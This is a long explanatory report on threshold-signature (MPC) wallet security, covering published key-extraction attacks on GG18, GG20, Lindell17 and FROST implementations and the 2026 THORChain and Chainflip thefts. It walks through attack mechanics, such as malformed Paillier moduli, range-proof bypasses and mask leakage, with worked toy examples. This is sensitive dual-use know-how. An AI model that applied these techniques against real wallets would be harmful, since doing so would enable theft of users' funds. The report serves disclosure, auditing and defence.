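The signer who holds k₁ and x₁ can calculate k₁x₁ alone. But k₁x₂ combines a secret from each signer, and neither can reveal theirs to the other. Calculating r requires another such product, as Tang (2026) explains in *Threshold ECDSA*. Schnorr signatures, a related method, avoid the problem because their equation adds k to a public multiple of x, so the signers only have to add up their separate results.

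### Multiplying with Paillier encryption

*Fast Multiparty Threshold ECDSA with Fast Trustless Setup* (Gennaro and Goldfeder, 2018) describes a fast threshold-signing protocol that works for any number of signers and needs no trusted dealer. Engineers call it GG18. Its 2020 successor, GG20, takes fewer rounds of messages. Binance, the bank ING and the wallet companies ZenGo and Safeheron released code for one or both protocols, and other companies built on that code.

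GG18 and GG20 rely on Paillier encryption, which lets someone multiply an encrypted number by a number of their own, and add another, without decrypting it. Each signer has a Paillier key whose public part is a modulus N, normally the product of two large secret primes and about 2,048 bits long. To multiply Alice's secret a by Bob's secret b:

1. Alice encrypts a under her own key and sends it to Bob.
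2. Bob multiplies the hidden number by b, adds a large random mask and sends back the result, still encrypted.
3. Alice decrypts it and gets a × b plus the mask.

Alice keeps her result and Bob keeps the mask, and the difference between them is the product of a and b. If a is 4, b is 5 and the mask is 7, Alice holds 27 and Bob holds 7. Neither learns the other's secret. Every pair of signers runs this exchange four times per signature, so five signers run it 40 times.

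All of this is safe only if everyone sends the right kind of number. Signers therefore attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Between them, the proofs have to guarantee that:

- N is the product of exactly two large primes.
- The number Alice encrypts lies in the permitted range, far below N.
- Bob's reply uses the share that he is publicly committed to.
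- The extra numbers that the range proofs depend on are well formed.

These proofs are slow, so Gennaro and Goldfeder wanted as few of them as possible. They included the range proof and the check on Bob's share, but conjectured that leaving them out would leak too little to matter. This was too optimistic, and in 2021 Tymokhanov and Shlomovits published an attack on the version without them.

### Four attacks by one dishonest signer

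In 2023 Fireblocks, which sells MPC custody, disclosed a group of flaws known as BitForge. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, by Fireblocks researchers Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024), describes four attacks. Each requires control of only one signer, such as a customer's phone or one of a custodian's servers.

| Signatures needed | Protocol | Weakness | What was at fault |
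|---|---|---|---|
| About a million per honest signer | GG18 and GG20, original settings | N could have small factors | The papers |
| 256 | Lindell17, for two signers | Software kept signing after a failure | Departures from the paper |
| 16 | GG18 and GG20, revised settings | N could have small factors | The papers |
| 1 | BitGo's own protocol | No zero-knowledge proofs | A departure from GG18 |

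Fireblocks competes with several of the companies whose vulnerabilities it reported, but its researchers tested two of the attacks on live systems. They opened their own wallets with ZenGo and BitGo and extracted each provider's key share from its servers.

### How a malformed modulus leaks a share

The GG18 and GG20 proofs checked only that the Paillier modulus N had no repeated prime factor, so a dishonest participant could build N from sixteen small primes and one large one and still pass.

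Alice then uses the small primes one at a time. For each prime p, she encrypts the enormous number N/p in place of her small secret. Bob multiplies it by his share and adds his mask, as usual. Paillier arithmetic wraps around to zero at N, and p times N/p is N, so the product depends only on the remainder when Bob's share is divided by p. If the mask is smaller than N/p, Alice can find that remainder by dividing the result by N/p and rounding down.

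In a simplified example without the encryption, Bob's share is 52 and N is 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 1,155.

| Prime p | Alice sends N/p | Bob's mask | Alice decrypts | Times N/p fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 385 | 20 | 405 | 1 |
| 5 | 231 | 90 | 552 | 2 |
| 7 | 165 | 140 | 635 | 3 |

In the last row, for example, Bob calculates 52 × 165 + 140 = 8,720, which leaves 635 after division by 1,155.

Alice now knows that Bob's share leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 after division by 3, 5 and 7. The only numbers below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) that leave 2 after division by 5 and 3 after division by 7 are 17, 52 and 87. Of these, only 52 leaves 1 after division by 3. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that exactly one number below 105 fits any such set of remainders.

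In the real attack, each of the sixteen primes is about 16 bits long, so their product is about 256 bits long. Bob's share is about the same length, so sixteen remainders are enough to determine the share. The revised protocols use a mask of at most 1,280 bits, but N/p is more than 2,000 bits long, so the mask doesn't hide the remainder.

The range proof should have caught the oversized number, but it doesn't catch it if the proof's challenge, a number the software obtains by hashing the messages, is a multiple of p. With a 16-bit prime, that happens about once in 65,000 attempts, and Alice can keep trying on her own computer until it does.

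A malicious signer can attack all the other signers at the same time, so a larger quorum does not raise the number of signatures she needs. She can also correct her later messages so that every signature is valid and nobody sees an error. A busy hot wallet would produce the sixteen signatures she needs very quickly.

The flaw was in the papers, since software that followed them exactly was still vulnerable. The security notice for Binance's library, tss-lib, as reproduced by Miggo, also attributes the vulnerability to the GG18 specification.

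An earlier repair had made a practical attack easier. In 2021 Makriyannis and Udi Peled reported a small leak in both protocols that they could not turn into a theft. Gennaro and Goldfeder's revision of GG18 that December closed the leak, but its new settings for both protocols shortened Bob's mask. The original mask could be as large as N and would have hidden the remainder completely. With the shorter mask, a practical attack needed sixteen signatures instead of about a million. Most libraries never adopted the revision, which happened to leave them less exposed.

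### Keys that leak through failed signatures

With the original, longer mask, Alice cannot read a remainder directly, but she can guess one and adjust her messages to match. The signature is valid only if her guess is right. She also has to guess a remainder of Bob's share of k, which changes every time, so each prime p takes about p² attempts.

Alice would have a 44% chance of recovering the key after 1.4 million signatures if she used the 39 smallest odd primes, according to Makriyannis and colleagues. If the software rejects very small factors, she has to use larger primes, and 1.8 billion signatures would give her only a 15% chance. Fireblocks (2023) had earlier estimated that the attack would take between 200,000 and 10 million failed signatures against a two-signer wallet. An exchange could plausibly reach a million signatures, since Binance 14 had sent 18.9 million transactions. But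 nearly all of Alice's attempts fail, so a custodian that investigates failures should notice long before she succeeds.

Failed signing attempts leak a key share much faster in Lindell17, a two-signer protocol that Yehuda Lindell published in 2017. A dishonest signer can send a message that produces a valid signature only if the last binary digit of the other signer's share is 0. Whether the signature is valid reveals that digit. Each further attempt reveals the next digit, so 256 attempts reveal the whole share.

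Lindell had anticipated this kind of leak and wrote that signers must stop permanently after an invalid signature, but the companies' software treated failures as ordinary errors and tried again. Makriyannis and colleagues found no safe implementation and counted five affected vendors and open-source libraries.

Following the rule would have let anyone able to corrupt one message lock the wallet permanently, and a company cannot easily tell an attack from a software bug. Koziel, Gordon and Gentry (2024) describe this global abort as a serious drawback of avoiding proofs during signing. Makriyannis and colleagues recommend adding the missing proof, which seems the better choice for a custodian that has to pay customers throughout the day.

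BitGo's protocol was a version of GG18 that omitted every zero-knowledge proof, so it was safe only if all signers followed the rules. A dishonest signer could send a number that was not a valid encryption and work out sixteen remainders from the reply, before the first signature was finished. Fireblocks' researchers extracted a key share from BitGo's servers in December 2022 and told the company immediately. As far as they know, BitGo stopped using the protocol soon afterward.

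### TSSHOCK and forged proofs

In 2023, Verichains, one of the two firms that later investigated the Bybit theft, disclosed another set of flaws, called TSSHOCK. This time the proofs were present, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues showed how to forge one of them in *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations*.

The forged proof concerns the extra numbers behind the range proofs. When a group creates a key, each signer supplies three of these numbers, Ñ, h₁ and h₂. If Alice later proves to Bob that her secret a lies in the permitted range, she uses Bob's numbers and reveals

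z = h₁ᵃ × h₂ᵇ mod Ñ

where the exponent b is now a random number that Alice picks to hide a. If Bob had chosen h₂ = 1, the random part would vanish, and with a suitable Ñ he could calculate a. Bob therefore has to prove at the start that h₁ is a power of h₂, which is impossible if h₂ is 1 and h₁ is not.

The proof consists of many short rounds. In each one Bob commits to a number, receives a challenge of 0 or 1, and answers it. A cheat who knows the challenge in advance can always prepare a good answer. Guessing the challenge works half the time, so the chance of cheating through 80 rounds is one in 2⁸⁰. In practice the software takes the challenges from a hash of all Bob's commitments, which should stop him from knowing them until the commitments are fixed.

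Several libraries had a coding error in how they hashed the commitments. They joined the commitments into one string with a separator between them, but did not record where each commitment ended. If the separator is a dollar sign, the pair "a$" and "b" produces the same string as "a" and "$b". Bob could therefore hash a string and look at the challenges before deciding how to divide the string into commitments that suited those challenges. Recording the length of each commitment fixes the error.

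The libraries of Axelar, ING and ZenGo replaced the many yes-or-no rounds with a single round whose challenge was a very large number. Bob can forge an answer whenever the challenge is a multiple of a small number he has chosen, and he can retry until it is, so the single round is weaker than it looks. Multichain, a bridge operator, kept the yes-or-no challenges but cut the number of rounds from 128 to one, which would let a cheat succeed after two tries on average. Both changes departed from the published design, presumably to save time.

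Nguyen and colleagues listed nine affected implementations in March 2023, including those of Binance, THORChain and the Threshold Network. In most of them, one dishonest signer could recover the key after a single signature. The attacker has to take part when the group creates the key or reshares it (deals out new shares, for example to admit a new member). A company that runs all its own servers can restrict who takes part, but bridges and similar networks often admit anyone who deposits enough money, so an attacker may be able to join without breaking into any system.

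### Secret-sharing errors that Trail of Bits found

Some of the same libraries had already leaked keys through a much simpler mistake. In December 2021, Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* described two bugs in tss-lib and most of its active forks (separately maintained copies).

The bugs concern how participants receive their shares. Software hides a secret in a polynomial such as 5 + 3x, where 5 is the secret. Each participant's share is the value of the polynomial at their ID number. Two shares are enough to recover a straight line, and therefore the secret, but one share alone reveals nothing.

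The libraries refused the ID 0 because a participant with that ID would receive the secret itself. But they accepted the ID q, which is equivalent to 0 because the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by q. With q = 7 in the example, a participant with the ID 7 receives 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 5, the secret. When a group creates a key together, each participant shares out a contribution this way. An attacker who registered with the ID q would receive every contribution in full and could add them up to get the whole key.

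The other bug let a malicious participant crash other participants' software by choosing an ID that differed from theirs by q, which made the software attempt to divide by zero. Both bugs were coding errors, and Trail of Bits called them examples of one of the few known weaknesses of secret sharing.

In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* disclosed a flaw that can make a key unusable but doesn't leak it. The flaw also involves the polynomials that participants contribute. If they are all straight lines, their sum is a straight line and two signers are enough. If one is a curve with an x² term, the sum is a curve and three signers are needed. In this way, a malicious participant could secretly raise the threshold above the total number of participants, after which nobody could sign.

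Trail of Bits noticed the problem while reviewing Chainflip's code, which contained an unusual extra check and was not vulnerable. It then found ten vulnerable codebases, including the reference implementation of FROST, a newer protocol. Simply counting the values that each participant published would have prevented the problem. These were coding errors, but the published resharing method in CGGMP21, another newer protocol, also omitted this check. A flaw in resharing could do more damage, because a wallet that reshares its key may already hold money, but Trail of Bits found no resharing software with the flaw.

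### Why audits missed the flaws and how fixes spread

Ordinary testing would not reveal most of these errors. When every signer is honest, the signatures are valid and the money arrives, whether or not the software checks for small factors. To expose the problem, a tester has to write a dishonest signer, and must already suspect what that signer would do.

An auditor who compares the code with the paper can find a missing step, but will approve a faithful copy of a flawed design. The papers also leave many details to programmers. In 2021 Trail of Bits complained that developers would find little guidance on the most common form of verifiable secret sharing beyond a Wikipedia article and the original 1987 paper. The faulty ID check looked correct at a glance because it excluded zero, and only someone thinking carefully about remainders would notice that it had to exclude q too.

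Audits caught some errors. An audit of a tss-lib fork maintained by the company IoFinnet found the ambiguous separator, and Binance's library later imported the fix from that fork.

A fork inherits its parent's bugs, but its developers must import each fix by hand. Trail of Bits reported the ID bug to Binance on 21 October 2021, then spent weeks looking for the same mistake elsewhere before notifying five more projects on 6 December. By 20 December, four of the five had patched their code, and Clover Network had not replied. Binance and Swingby each needed another patch for a subsequent bug. Five of the six projects appeared on Verichains' list fifteen months later, so fixing one serious flaw evidently did not lead to a review that found the others.

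In 2023, Fireblocks had no list of affected companies, so its researchers searched for forks of vulnerable libraries and for marketing material that mentioned MPC, then wrote to everyone they suspected was affected. They gave recipients 90 days from early May before publishing. Some companies did not at first understand how serious the problem was, but none asked for more time. The GG18 and GG20 flaws alone affected more than ten vendors and libraries.

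A company that wants to update may not be able to do so alone. Correcting the ambiguous separator changes every hash, so all the signers in a group have to switch together. tss-lib's fix for BitForge added two proofs from CGGMP21, which show that N is the product of two primes and that both primes are larger than 2²⁵⁶.

None of these disclosures reported a theft. But in May 2026 a thief exploited a flawed GG20 implementation to take about $10.7 million from a THORChain vault, according to zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org*.

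### Errors that keep recurring

The guide that zkSecurity announced is meant to collect such mistakes. Contributors from zkSecurity, Trail of Bits, Partisia and Zama maintain it, and it includes instructions for AI systems that help review code. Its categories include failing to check incoming values, as in the ID bug; recovering badly from failures, as in the Lindell17 software; and choosing bad building blocks, such as a Paillier modulus with small factors.

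Developers were still failing to check incoming values properly in 2025. An audit of Symbiotic Relay, a system in which validators sign jointly, found that it accepted public keys without checking that they belonged to the right mathematical group. An attacker could have registered a specially chosen key and forged signatures.

Another common error is allowing a signature made for one purpose to be used for another. NEAR's MPC network offered one function that signed any data a user supplied and another that certified transactions on other blockchains, and both could use the same key. A user could have had the first function sign a false certificate, then presented it to a bridge as genuine. This would not have leaked any key shares. NEAR now assigns each key a single purpose.

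Old data can be dangerous as well. To save time, some systems prepare presignatures, which contain shares of k, before they know what they will sign. Each one is safe to use only once. If a system signs two payments with the same k, the value of r is also the same, and subtracting one signature equation from the other gives

k = (s₁ − s₂)/(m₁ − m₂) mod q

If a presignature is used to sign two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key. Restoring a server from a backup can bring used presignatures back, so the key can leak even when the protocol and code are correct. Blockdaemon, which sells signing software, tells its customers to delete presignatures before making a backup or when restoring one.

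### What newer protocols remove

Three newer designs each do away with part of what went wrong in GG18 and GG20.

| Protocol | What it removes | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| CGGMP21 | Reliance on unchecked Paillier keys | Paillier encryption and many proofs |
| DKLS | Paillier encryption and its range proofs | A way to multiply secrets in pairs |
| FROST | The multiplication of secrets | Safe key generation, and a blockchain that accepts Schnorr signatures |

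CGGMP21, whose designers include Gennaro, Goldfeder and Makriyannis, keeps the Paillier method, adds the proofs that GG18 lacked, and lets the group identify a signer who cheats. Its weakness is that programmers have to implement every proof correctly. In November 2024 the developers of an open-source CGGMP21 library fixed an ambiguity in how it derived proof challenges, the same general kind of error as in TSSHOCK. GitLab's *cggmp21 vulnerable to ambiguous challenge derivation* (2024) notes that nobody knew whether an attacker could exploit it.

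A year later, the paper itself turned out to be incomplete. Varlakov (2025), in *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained*, writes that the 2021 version left out one check from the proof that N is well formed. The security proof assumed that signers made this check, but the instructions omitted it. Dfns, the custody vendor where Varlakov works, had followed those instructions in the library, so a single malicious signer could reconstruct the full private key, according to RustSec, which publishes security notices for the Rust programming language. A revised paper, CGGMP24, includes the check. Dfns says that no customer lost money and that more than 99% of its customers used a different protocol.

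Varlakov also describes a forgery that works even when the code skips no checks, provided the system uses presignatures and its signers see only a payment's hash. An attacker who knows the public part of a presignature can calculate a different, harmless-looking hash, have the group sign it, and convert the result into a valid signature for a payment that nobody approved. The designers cannot fix this without changing the protocol, so the new library does not allow presignatures to be used with hash-only signing. A custodian can avoid the problem by giving every signer the full payment details.

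*Threshold ECDSA from ECDSA Assumptions* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2019) describes DKLS, which multiplies secrets using oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. DKLS has no Paillier modulus for an attacker to malform, and none of the BitForge attacks apply to its current version. But Trail of Bits found a DKLS-type implementation in which a consistency check passed or failed depending on secret bits. A cheating participant could learn a few bits from each attempt and eventually recover the key, much as in the Lindell17 attack. The remedy is to discard the shared setup with any participant who fails the check, so the security of DKLS also depends on how software responds to a failure.

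FROST simplifies the protocol most because it produces Schnorr signatures, which don't need Paillier keys, range proofs or secret multiplication. Reviewers have much less to check, but FROST was still vulnerable to the 2024 key-generation flaw. Custodians can use it for Bitcoin, which accepts Schnorr signatures. Ordinary Ethereum accounts accept only ECDSA, so MPC wallets there still need one of the more complex ECDSA protocols.

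## Threshold-signature thefts at THORChain and Chainflip

In 2026 thieves robbed two swap networks that had split their keys among many independent operators. At THORChain the thief joined the signers and exploited flaws in GG20 signing software to work out a whole key. At Chainflip the thief seems to have used a bug in networking code to copy key shares from the validators' machines.

### How the thief joined THORChain's signers

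In May 2026, THORChain kept its coins in five vaults, each with its own key. Anyone who deposits enough RUNE, the network's coin, can apply to run a node. Roughly every three days the network admits some nodes and retires others, and the nodes assigned to each vault create a new key. A vault with 18 nodes needs 12 of them to sign. Peterson (2026), writing for Blockworks, asked how one node in a network of more than 100 could rob a vault. This was possible partly because the thief had to defeat only the small group that held that vault's key.

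The preparations took about three weeks. CryptoDiffer's *THORChain Hit by $10.7M Exploit. 5 of 6 Vaults Survived* (2026) reports that the tracing firm Chainalysis followed them back to late April, when a linked wallet converted Monero, a coin designed to hide its transaction history, and used the proceeds to buy a place on THORChain. On 1 May, someone THORChain presumes was the attacker joined the developers' Discord channel with a new account and repeatedly asked how to get a node admitted. The next change of nodes was delayed for unrelated reasons, so the network did not admit the newcomer's node until 13 May. The node had about 635,000 RUNE behind it, and the network assigned it to a vault at random.

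The node took part in signing and repeatedly made it fail. THORChain counted 864 failures over two and a half days. By 15 May the thief had the vault's whole key and could sign alone. The thief took about $10.7 million from the vault, across at least nine blockchains by Peterson's count.

### Three weaknesses in the same exchange

THORChain ran GG20 on version 0.1.6 of its own fork of tss-lib, Binance's public library. In August THORChain published a technical account of three weaknesses in that version, all affecting the step in which two signers multiply their secrets using Paillier encryption.

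One flaw, which Fireblocks had disclosed as part of BitForge, was an incomplete check on the Paillier modulus N. THORChain's software checked that N was 2,048 bits long, had no prime factor below 1,000 and had no repeated prime factor. The attacker passed these checks by multiplying 17 different 17-bit primes by one very large prime. The smallest of the 17 was 65,537, the first prime above 2¹⁶.

As in BitForge, the attacker then had to send N/p, where p is one of the small primes, in place of an honest secret. The range-proof check should have rejected this number, which is about 2,031 bits long. The proof contains a commitment, a number that ties it to the encrypted secret. But the software accepted a commitment of 1, which doesn't tie the proof to any particular secret because 1 raised to any power is still 1. The attacker could then search for other values that made the proof pass, which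 takes about a second per prime on a laptop.

The third weakness exposed the mask, the random number that the honest signer adds to hide the product. It shows up in the simplified example used earlier, where Bob's share is 52, N is 1,155 and the dishonest signer, Alice, sends N/7, or 165. Suppose Bob now picks a mask of 700, which is much larger than before. He calculates

52 × 165 + 700 = 9,280

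which leaves 40 after division by 1,155. Alice learns nothing from 40 by itself, because for every possible remainder of Bob's share there is some mask that would have produced it.

However, Bob also has to prove that he followed the rules, and his proof includes the number

response = challenge × mask + blinding number

Alice knows the challenge. If it is 100 and Bob's random blinding number is 1,000, the response is 71,000. Dividing by 100 gives her an estimate of 710 for the mask. She subtracts 710 from 40, adds 1,155 to make the result positive, and gets 485. Dividing that by 165 gives about 2.94, which she rounds to 3, the correct remainder when 52 is divided by 7. Her estimate was off by 10, but it only needed to be within half of 165. With a blinding number of 50 million, the same division would have given 500,700, which is too far from the mask to be useful.

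In version 0.1.6, Bob drew both the mask and the blinding number from ranges about as large as N, while the challenge could be 256 bits long. Dividing by the challenge therefore left an error of about 1,792 bits, far smaller than N/p, which had 2,031 bits.

The theft was much faster than expected from published research because the mask leaked, after which around 16 signings were enough to recover a key share. The published attack on the long mask that THORChain still used relies on guessing and needs about a million signatures per honest signer. THORChain signs only thousands of transactions before a vault changes its key, so a thief relying on guesses would almost certainly have run out of time.

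To get more signings, the attacker's node also made the third round of messages fail after collecting a remainder in the second, and the other nodes then retried the same payment. Different nodes may sign different payments, so the attacker needed more than the minimum number of signings to collect enough shares, though 864 attempts still seems like a lot.

### A new attack on an old library

THORChain calls the attack a zero-day, meaning one that defenders could not have known about. It argues that each of the three weaknesses looked minor alone and that nobody had described them together. In late 2025 its team re-checked BitForge and TSSHOCK and concluded that neither attack worked against its version. Earlier audits had not found this attack route either.

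Outside analysts put more weight on the neglected updates. QuillAudits said the library was three years behind on security releases and that the class of vulnerability had been public since 2023. The newsletter post *THORChain Vault $10M Drain* first examined a separate problem with vault migration, then added an update blaming a signing library that THORChain had never updated, although fixes existed.

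The two sides largely agree on the facts. By THORChain's own account, Binance fixed two of the weaknesses in its library in August 2023 and the remaining one in 2024. THORChain also says that fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack. The combination may well have been new, but THORChain could have protected itself without knowing about it by installing a release that had been available for 33 months.

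THORChain also seems to slightly overstate how new the attack was. It says that only the faulty modulus check matched anything in the public literature, but Fireblocks' researchers had already published a way to get past the range proof through repeated attempts, and the search THORChain describes looks very similar. The leaking mask, which made the attack fast, does not seem to have been publicly known.

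Importing fixes slowly was defensible because any change to cryptographic code can introduce new errors, and importing fixes one at a time can be worse than importing none. The upstream fix for the leaking mask shortens the mask to about 1,280 bits so that the blinding number can cover it. If THORChain had imported that fix without also importing the one for malformed moduli, it would have recreated the conditions for the published attack that needs only 16 signatures.

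THORChain's other reason was that it planned to replace GG20 with DKLS, which doesn't use Paillier encryption. Standard DKLS software lacked identifiable aborts, which let a group work out who made a signing fail, so in November 2025 THORChain hired Silence Labs to build a version that had them. According to THORChain, delivery was due in the first half of 2026. The theft happened in the middle of that period. The planned replacement might excuse leaving the old code alone for its last few months, but not the earlier delay, because the contract with Silence Labs began more than two years after the first fixes appeared.

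About six weeks before the theft, THORChain had also suspended its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws, because its security team was receiving too many poor reports written by AI. The suspension removed one lawful way to profit from finding such a flaw, although there is no sign that anyone else had found this one.

THORChain cites its own attempt to reproduce the theft as evidence of the attacker's skill. Its team knew where to look, already had the compromised key shares and used the most advanced AI models available, yet two cryptographers still had to work around the clock with the models to get a working attack. But the attempt dates from mid-2026, and newer models may need less help. Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit* reported that Ledger's chief technology officer, Guillemet, warned soon after the theft that AI may be making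 this sort of attack easier.

In August, THORChain said it had moved to a patched version of GG20 and that the repairs were delaying its wider plans for new cryptography.

### What the balance checks caught

THORChain checks its balances before and after it pays out. The nodes' simulation before signing never ran on 15 May because the thief signed alone, leaving the nodes with "no signing to catch", according to Rekt's *THORChain*.

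The later check compares what each vault should hold with its balances on the blockchains. If more than 66% of nodes find a shortfall of over 1% on the same chain, trading on that chain stops automatically. This check worked. It detected the missing money within minutes and had halted signing and trading on six chains within about 52 minutes. Node operators then added manual pauses and voted to stop the whole network.

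THORChain's reports differ on how well this response worked. The May report says that the automatic systems performed as designed and contained the damage to one vault, while the July report says that they did not stop the attack. The July report is closer to the truth about the stolen money, because a halt stops only the nodes that obey it, and a thief who already has the key can keep spending. The July report also says that the thief took everything in one transaction. That can't be literally true if coins left on nine chains, but the transfers were evidently too quick for any halt to matter.

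The other four vaults survived mainly because they had different keys. (CryptoDiffer counted five survivors out of six, but THORChain and Rekt both give a total of five vaults.) To rob another vault the same way, the thief needed another node in it, with another deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. THORChain's working theory is that the attacker could not afford one. After the theft the attacker could have afforded several, but by then the halt helped because the operators had also voted to stop admitting nodes. The same vote kept the malicious node from leaving. Coins on Solana were safe because they depend on a different type of signature that doesn't involve Paillier keys.

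### Chainflip

Chainflip's validators also hold shares of the keys to its vaults, but they use FROST, the simpler protocol for Schnorr signatures. According to Chainflip's *FROST Signature Scheme*, the network chose it partly because GG20 becomes unwieldy in large groups, and Chainflip wanted vaults that needed 100 of 150 validators to sign. Trail of Bits had reviewed its FROST code in 2023. The network also changed its keys every three days, so when the money disappeared on 21 November 2026, White noted that it was unclear how anyone could have obtained a key.

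Two days later, Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gave a provisional answer unrelated to the signing mathematics. The attacker registered as a candidate validator with the minimum deposit of 20,500 FLIP, the network's coin. The network never admitted the candidate to the signing group, but the current validators' machines accepted its connections because a candidate must be able to communicate with them before it can join.

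Chainflip's investigation indicates that the attacker used those connections to exploit a memory-safety flaw in a third-party networking library. Such a flaw lets a crafted message overwrite or read parts of a program's memory that it should not reach. In this case it apparently let the attacker run code on validators' machines and copy the key shares stored there. Chainflip says it has not fully confirmed every step, and it has not named the library.

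The table combines Chainflip's timeline with the later events given in Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 11:00 | The attacker's account registers as a candidate |
| 11:07 | Validators begin accepting its connections |
| 21 November, 06:41 | The thief takes 122.86 bitcoin |
| 06:49 | A monitor posts a warning to an internal channel |
| 07:11 | The thief empties the Ethereum vault of 520 ether and about $4 million in USDC and USDT |
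| 07:41 | A team member raises the alarm |
| 08:10–08:22 | Chainflip proposes and completes a change of keys |
| 08:31 | Swaps, deposits and withdrawals have stopped |
| 08:53 | The Ethereum vault switches to its new key |
| 10:00 | A multisignature wallet suspends the Ethereum vault contract |
| 11:24 | The thief takes the remaining 10.48 bitcoin with the old key |

The total was about $12.6 million, effectively everything in the two vaults.

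Changing keys every three days did not help because the first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker first connected. Regular changes stop a thief who collects key shares from one operator after another over weeks, but they offer little protection against someone who can use the same bug on every machine.

Onchain Diary calls the slow alarm the most expensive part of the incident. The monitor was still on trial and had raised false alarms before, so Chainflip had not connected it to the system that wakes people up. A faster reaction might have saved the Ethereum vault, but there was little time, because the thief emptied it 22 minutes after the warning. When Chainflip later changed its keys, the Ethereum vault switched 43 minutes after the proposal, so a key change started at 06:49 would have come too late. Suspending the contract immediately could have worked.

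The last theft came three hours after the new keys became active. A new key protects bitcoin only once the coins are moved to an address it controls, and until then the old key can still spend them. According to Chainflip's *Bitcoin Vault Design*, the network deliberately keeps access to older deposit addresses after changing keys. Nobody has said publicly whether the 10.48 bitcoin were at such addresses or why they had not been moved.

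The quorum was also smaller in practice than 100 of 150. In September, Chainflip's *Proposal 008 Passed* (2026) reported a vote among the 128 nodes then in the group, with a two-thirds mark of 85. One operator, Burnonomics, ran 14 of the nodes, and another ran four. An intruder who took over Burnonomics' systems might therefore have collected 14 shares at once.

Even so, a thief who had to find a separate way into each of 85 machines would probably have given up. The theft was feasible because the validators ran the same software with the same flawed library. The attacker needed only one flaw and could exploit it on machine after machine with the same program, which made this a common-cause failure. Adding validators with the same software would not have fixed this weakness.

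On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026) reported that Chainflip had not set terms for affected users or a date for restarting.

### When anyone can become a signer

Before THORChain had confirmed the cause of its theft, Guillemet outlined a possible attack in which someone broke into a validator, waited for it to join a vault and then exploited malformed proofs. The actual attacker paid for a place as a validator instead of breaking into one. The Chainflip attacker only had to apply for a place.

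When anyone with a deposit can join a signing group, custodians have to assume that some signers are thieves. A threshold-signature scheme is supposed to tolerate this, so in theory several of THORChain's 18 signers could have been criminals without endangering the vault. But the scheme loses this protection if one dishonest signer can break the protocol, and a thief can easily join an open group.

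Networks like these rely on node operators' deposits to discourage cheating. If the cryptography works, a thief needs to control twelve nodes in the same vault. That takes several million dollars in deposits and considerable luck, because THORChain assigns nodes to vaults at random. The flaw let the attacker steal $10.7 million with only one deposit. THORChain also fines nodes that make a signing fail, but it sets these smaller penalties for honest operators with unreliable machines, and they did not deter the attacker, who paid them.

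THORChain is considering a minimum wallet age for running a node and smaller vaults for newcomers. Both would make an attack harder and give the developers more time to patch, but neither would do much against a patient group such as the one that cultivated Drift's staff for six months. THORChain is also starting to track signing failures by node, which seems more promising. Such tracking would have immediately exposed a node that failed every four minutes for two and a half days, and the operators could have removed it before it had collected enough shares.

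Its most ambitious idea is to give each vault two keys, protected by different cryptography, and require a signature from both. That would have stopped the GG20 attack, because a thief would have had to break the other system as well. It might not have stopped an attack like the one on Chainflip, because an intruder who could run code on a validator's machine could copy its shares of both keys if they were stored there together. To prevent that, operators would have to keep the shares apart from the software that communicates with untrusted parties, for instance on a separate machine that accepts only a few simple requests from that software. Even then, the separate machine would need its own way to check payments, or an intruder could get it to sign a fraudulent one, as the Binance attackers did.

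## How much theft is due to stolen keys

The Chainflip thief apparently copied key shares, while the Binance thieves got the exchange's own servers to sign for them. Annual statistics on cryptocurrency theft often group both kinds of theft together, which has encouraged the common claim that private key compromise is the leading cause of theft by value. For recent years, that claim is true only if "compromise" includes cases in which the thief never obtained the key.

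Key theft, in which a thief obtains a key or enough shares to sign alone, differs from key misuse, in which a thief gets the rightful holder's staff or machines to sign. A custodian deciding what to fix needs to know which one it faces, because better storage makes keys harder to copy but does little to stop a holder from signing the wrong payload.

### What the yearly figures count

The main statistics are compiled by private companies that sell tracing services (Chainalysis and TRM Labs) or security reviews (CertiK, Hacken and Halborn). Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, notes that Chainalysis helps government agencies seize illicit funds and helps crypto companies with compliance. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) recommends the firm's own screening products. All five companies benefit when theft looks like a growing problem, but they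 have no obvious reason to exaggerate key theft in particular. Errors are more likely to arise because tracing shows where coins went but doesn't show how the thief got the signature.

The firms also define their categories differently. In TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), "infrastructure attacks" include attacks on wallet infrastructure, privileged access and the web pages that users see, as well as stolen keys. Hacken uses "access control exploits" for failures of operational security generally. CertiK's *Hack3d* has a separate category for supply-chain attacks, which reach the victim through a supplier. The most careful definitions are Halborn's, which Chainalysis (2024) used for thefts from decentralized finance, or DeFi (trading and lending services run by contracts on a blockchain). They distinguish a compromised private key from a compromised server, a compromised third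 party and phishing.

| Firm and period | Sample | Category | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis with Halborn, 2023 | 50 largest DeFi hacks | Compromised private key | 47.8% |
| Chainalysis, January–November 2024 | $2.2 billion, 303 hacks | Private key compromise | 43.8% |
| Hacken, 2024 | Hacks, phishing and investment frauds | Access control exploits | 60.3% |
| Chainalysis, first quarter of 2025 | Total not given | Private key compromise | 88% |
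| TRM Labs, 2025 | $2.87 billion, nearly 150 hacks | Infrastructure attacks | 76% |
| CertiK, 2025 | $3.35 billion, hacks and scams | Supply chain | 43% |
| Hacken, 2025 | $4.0 billion, same types as 2024 | Access control exploits | 53.0% |
| TRM Labs, first half of 2026 | $972 million, 207 hacks | Infrastructure and operational compromise | 76% |

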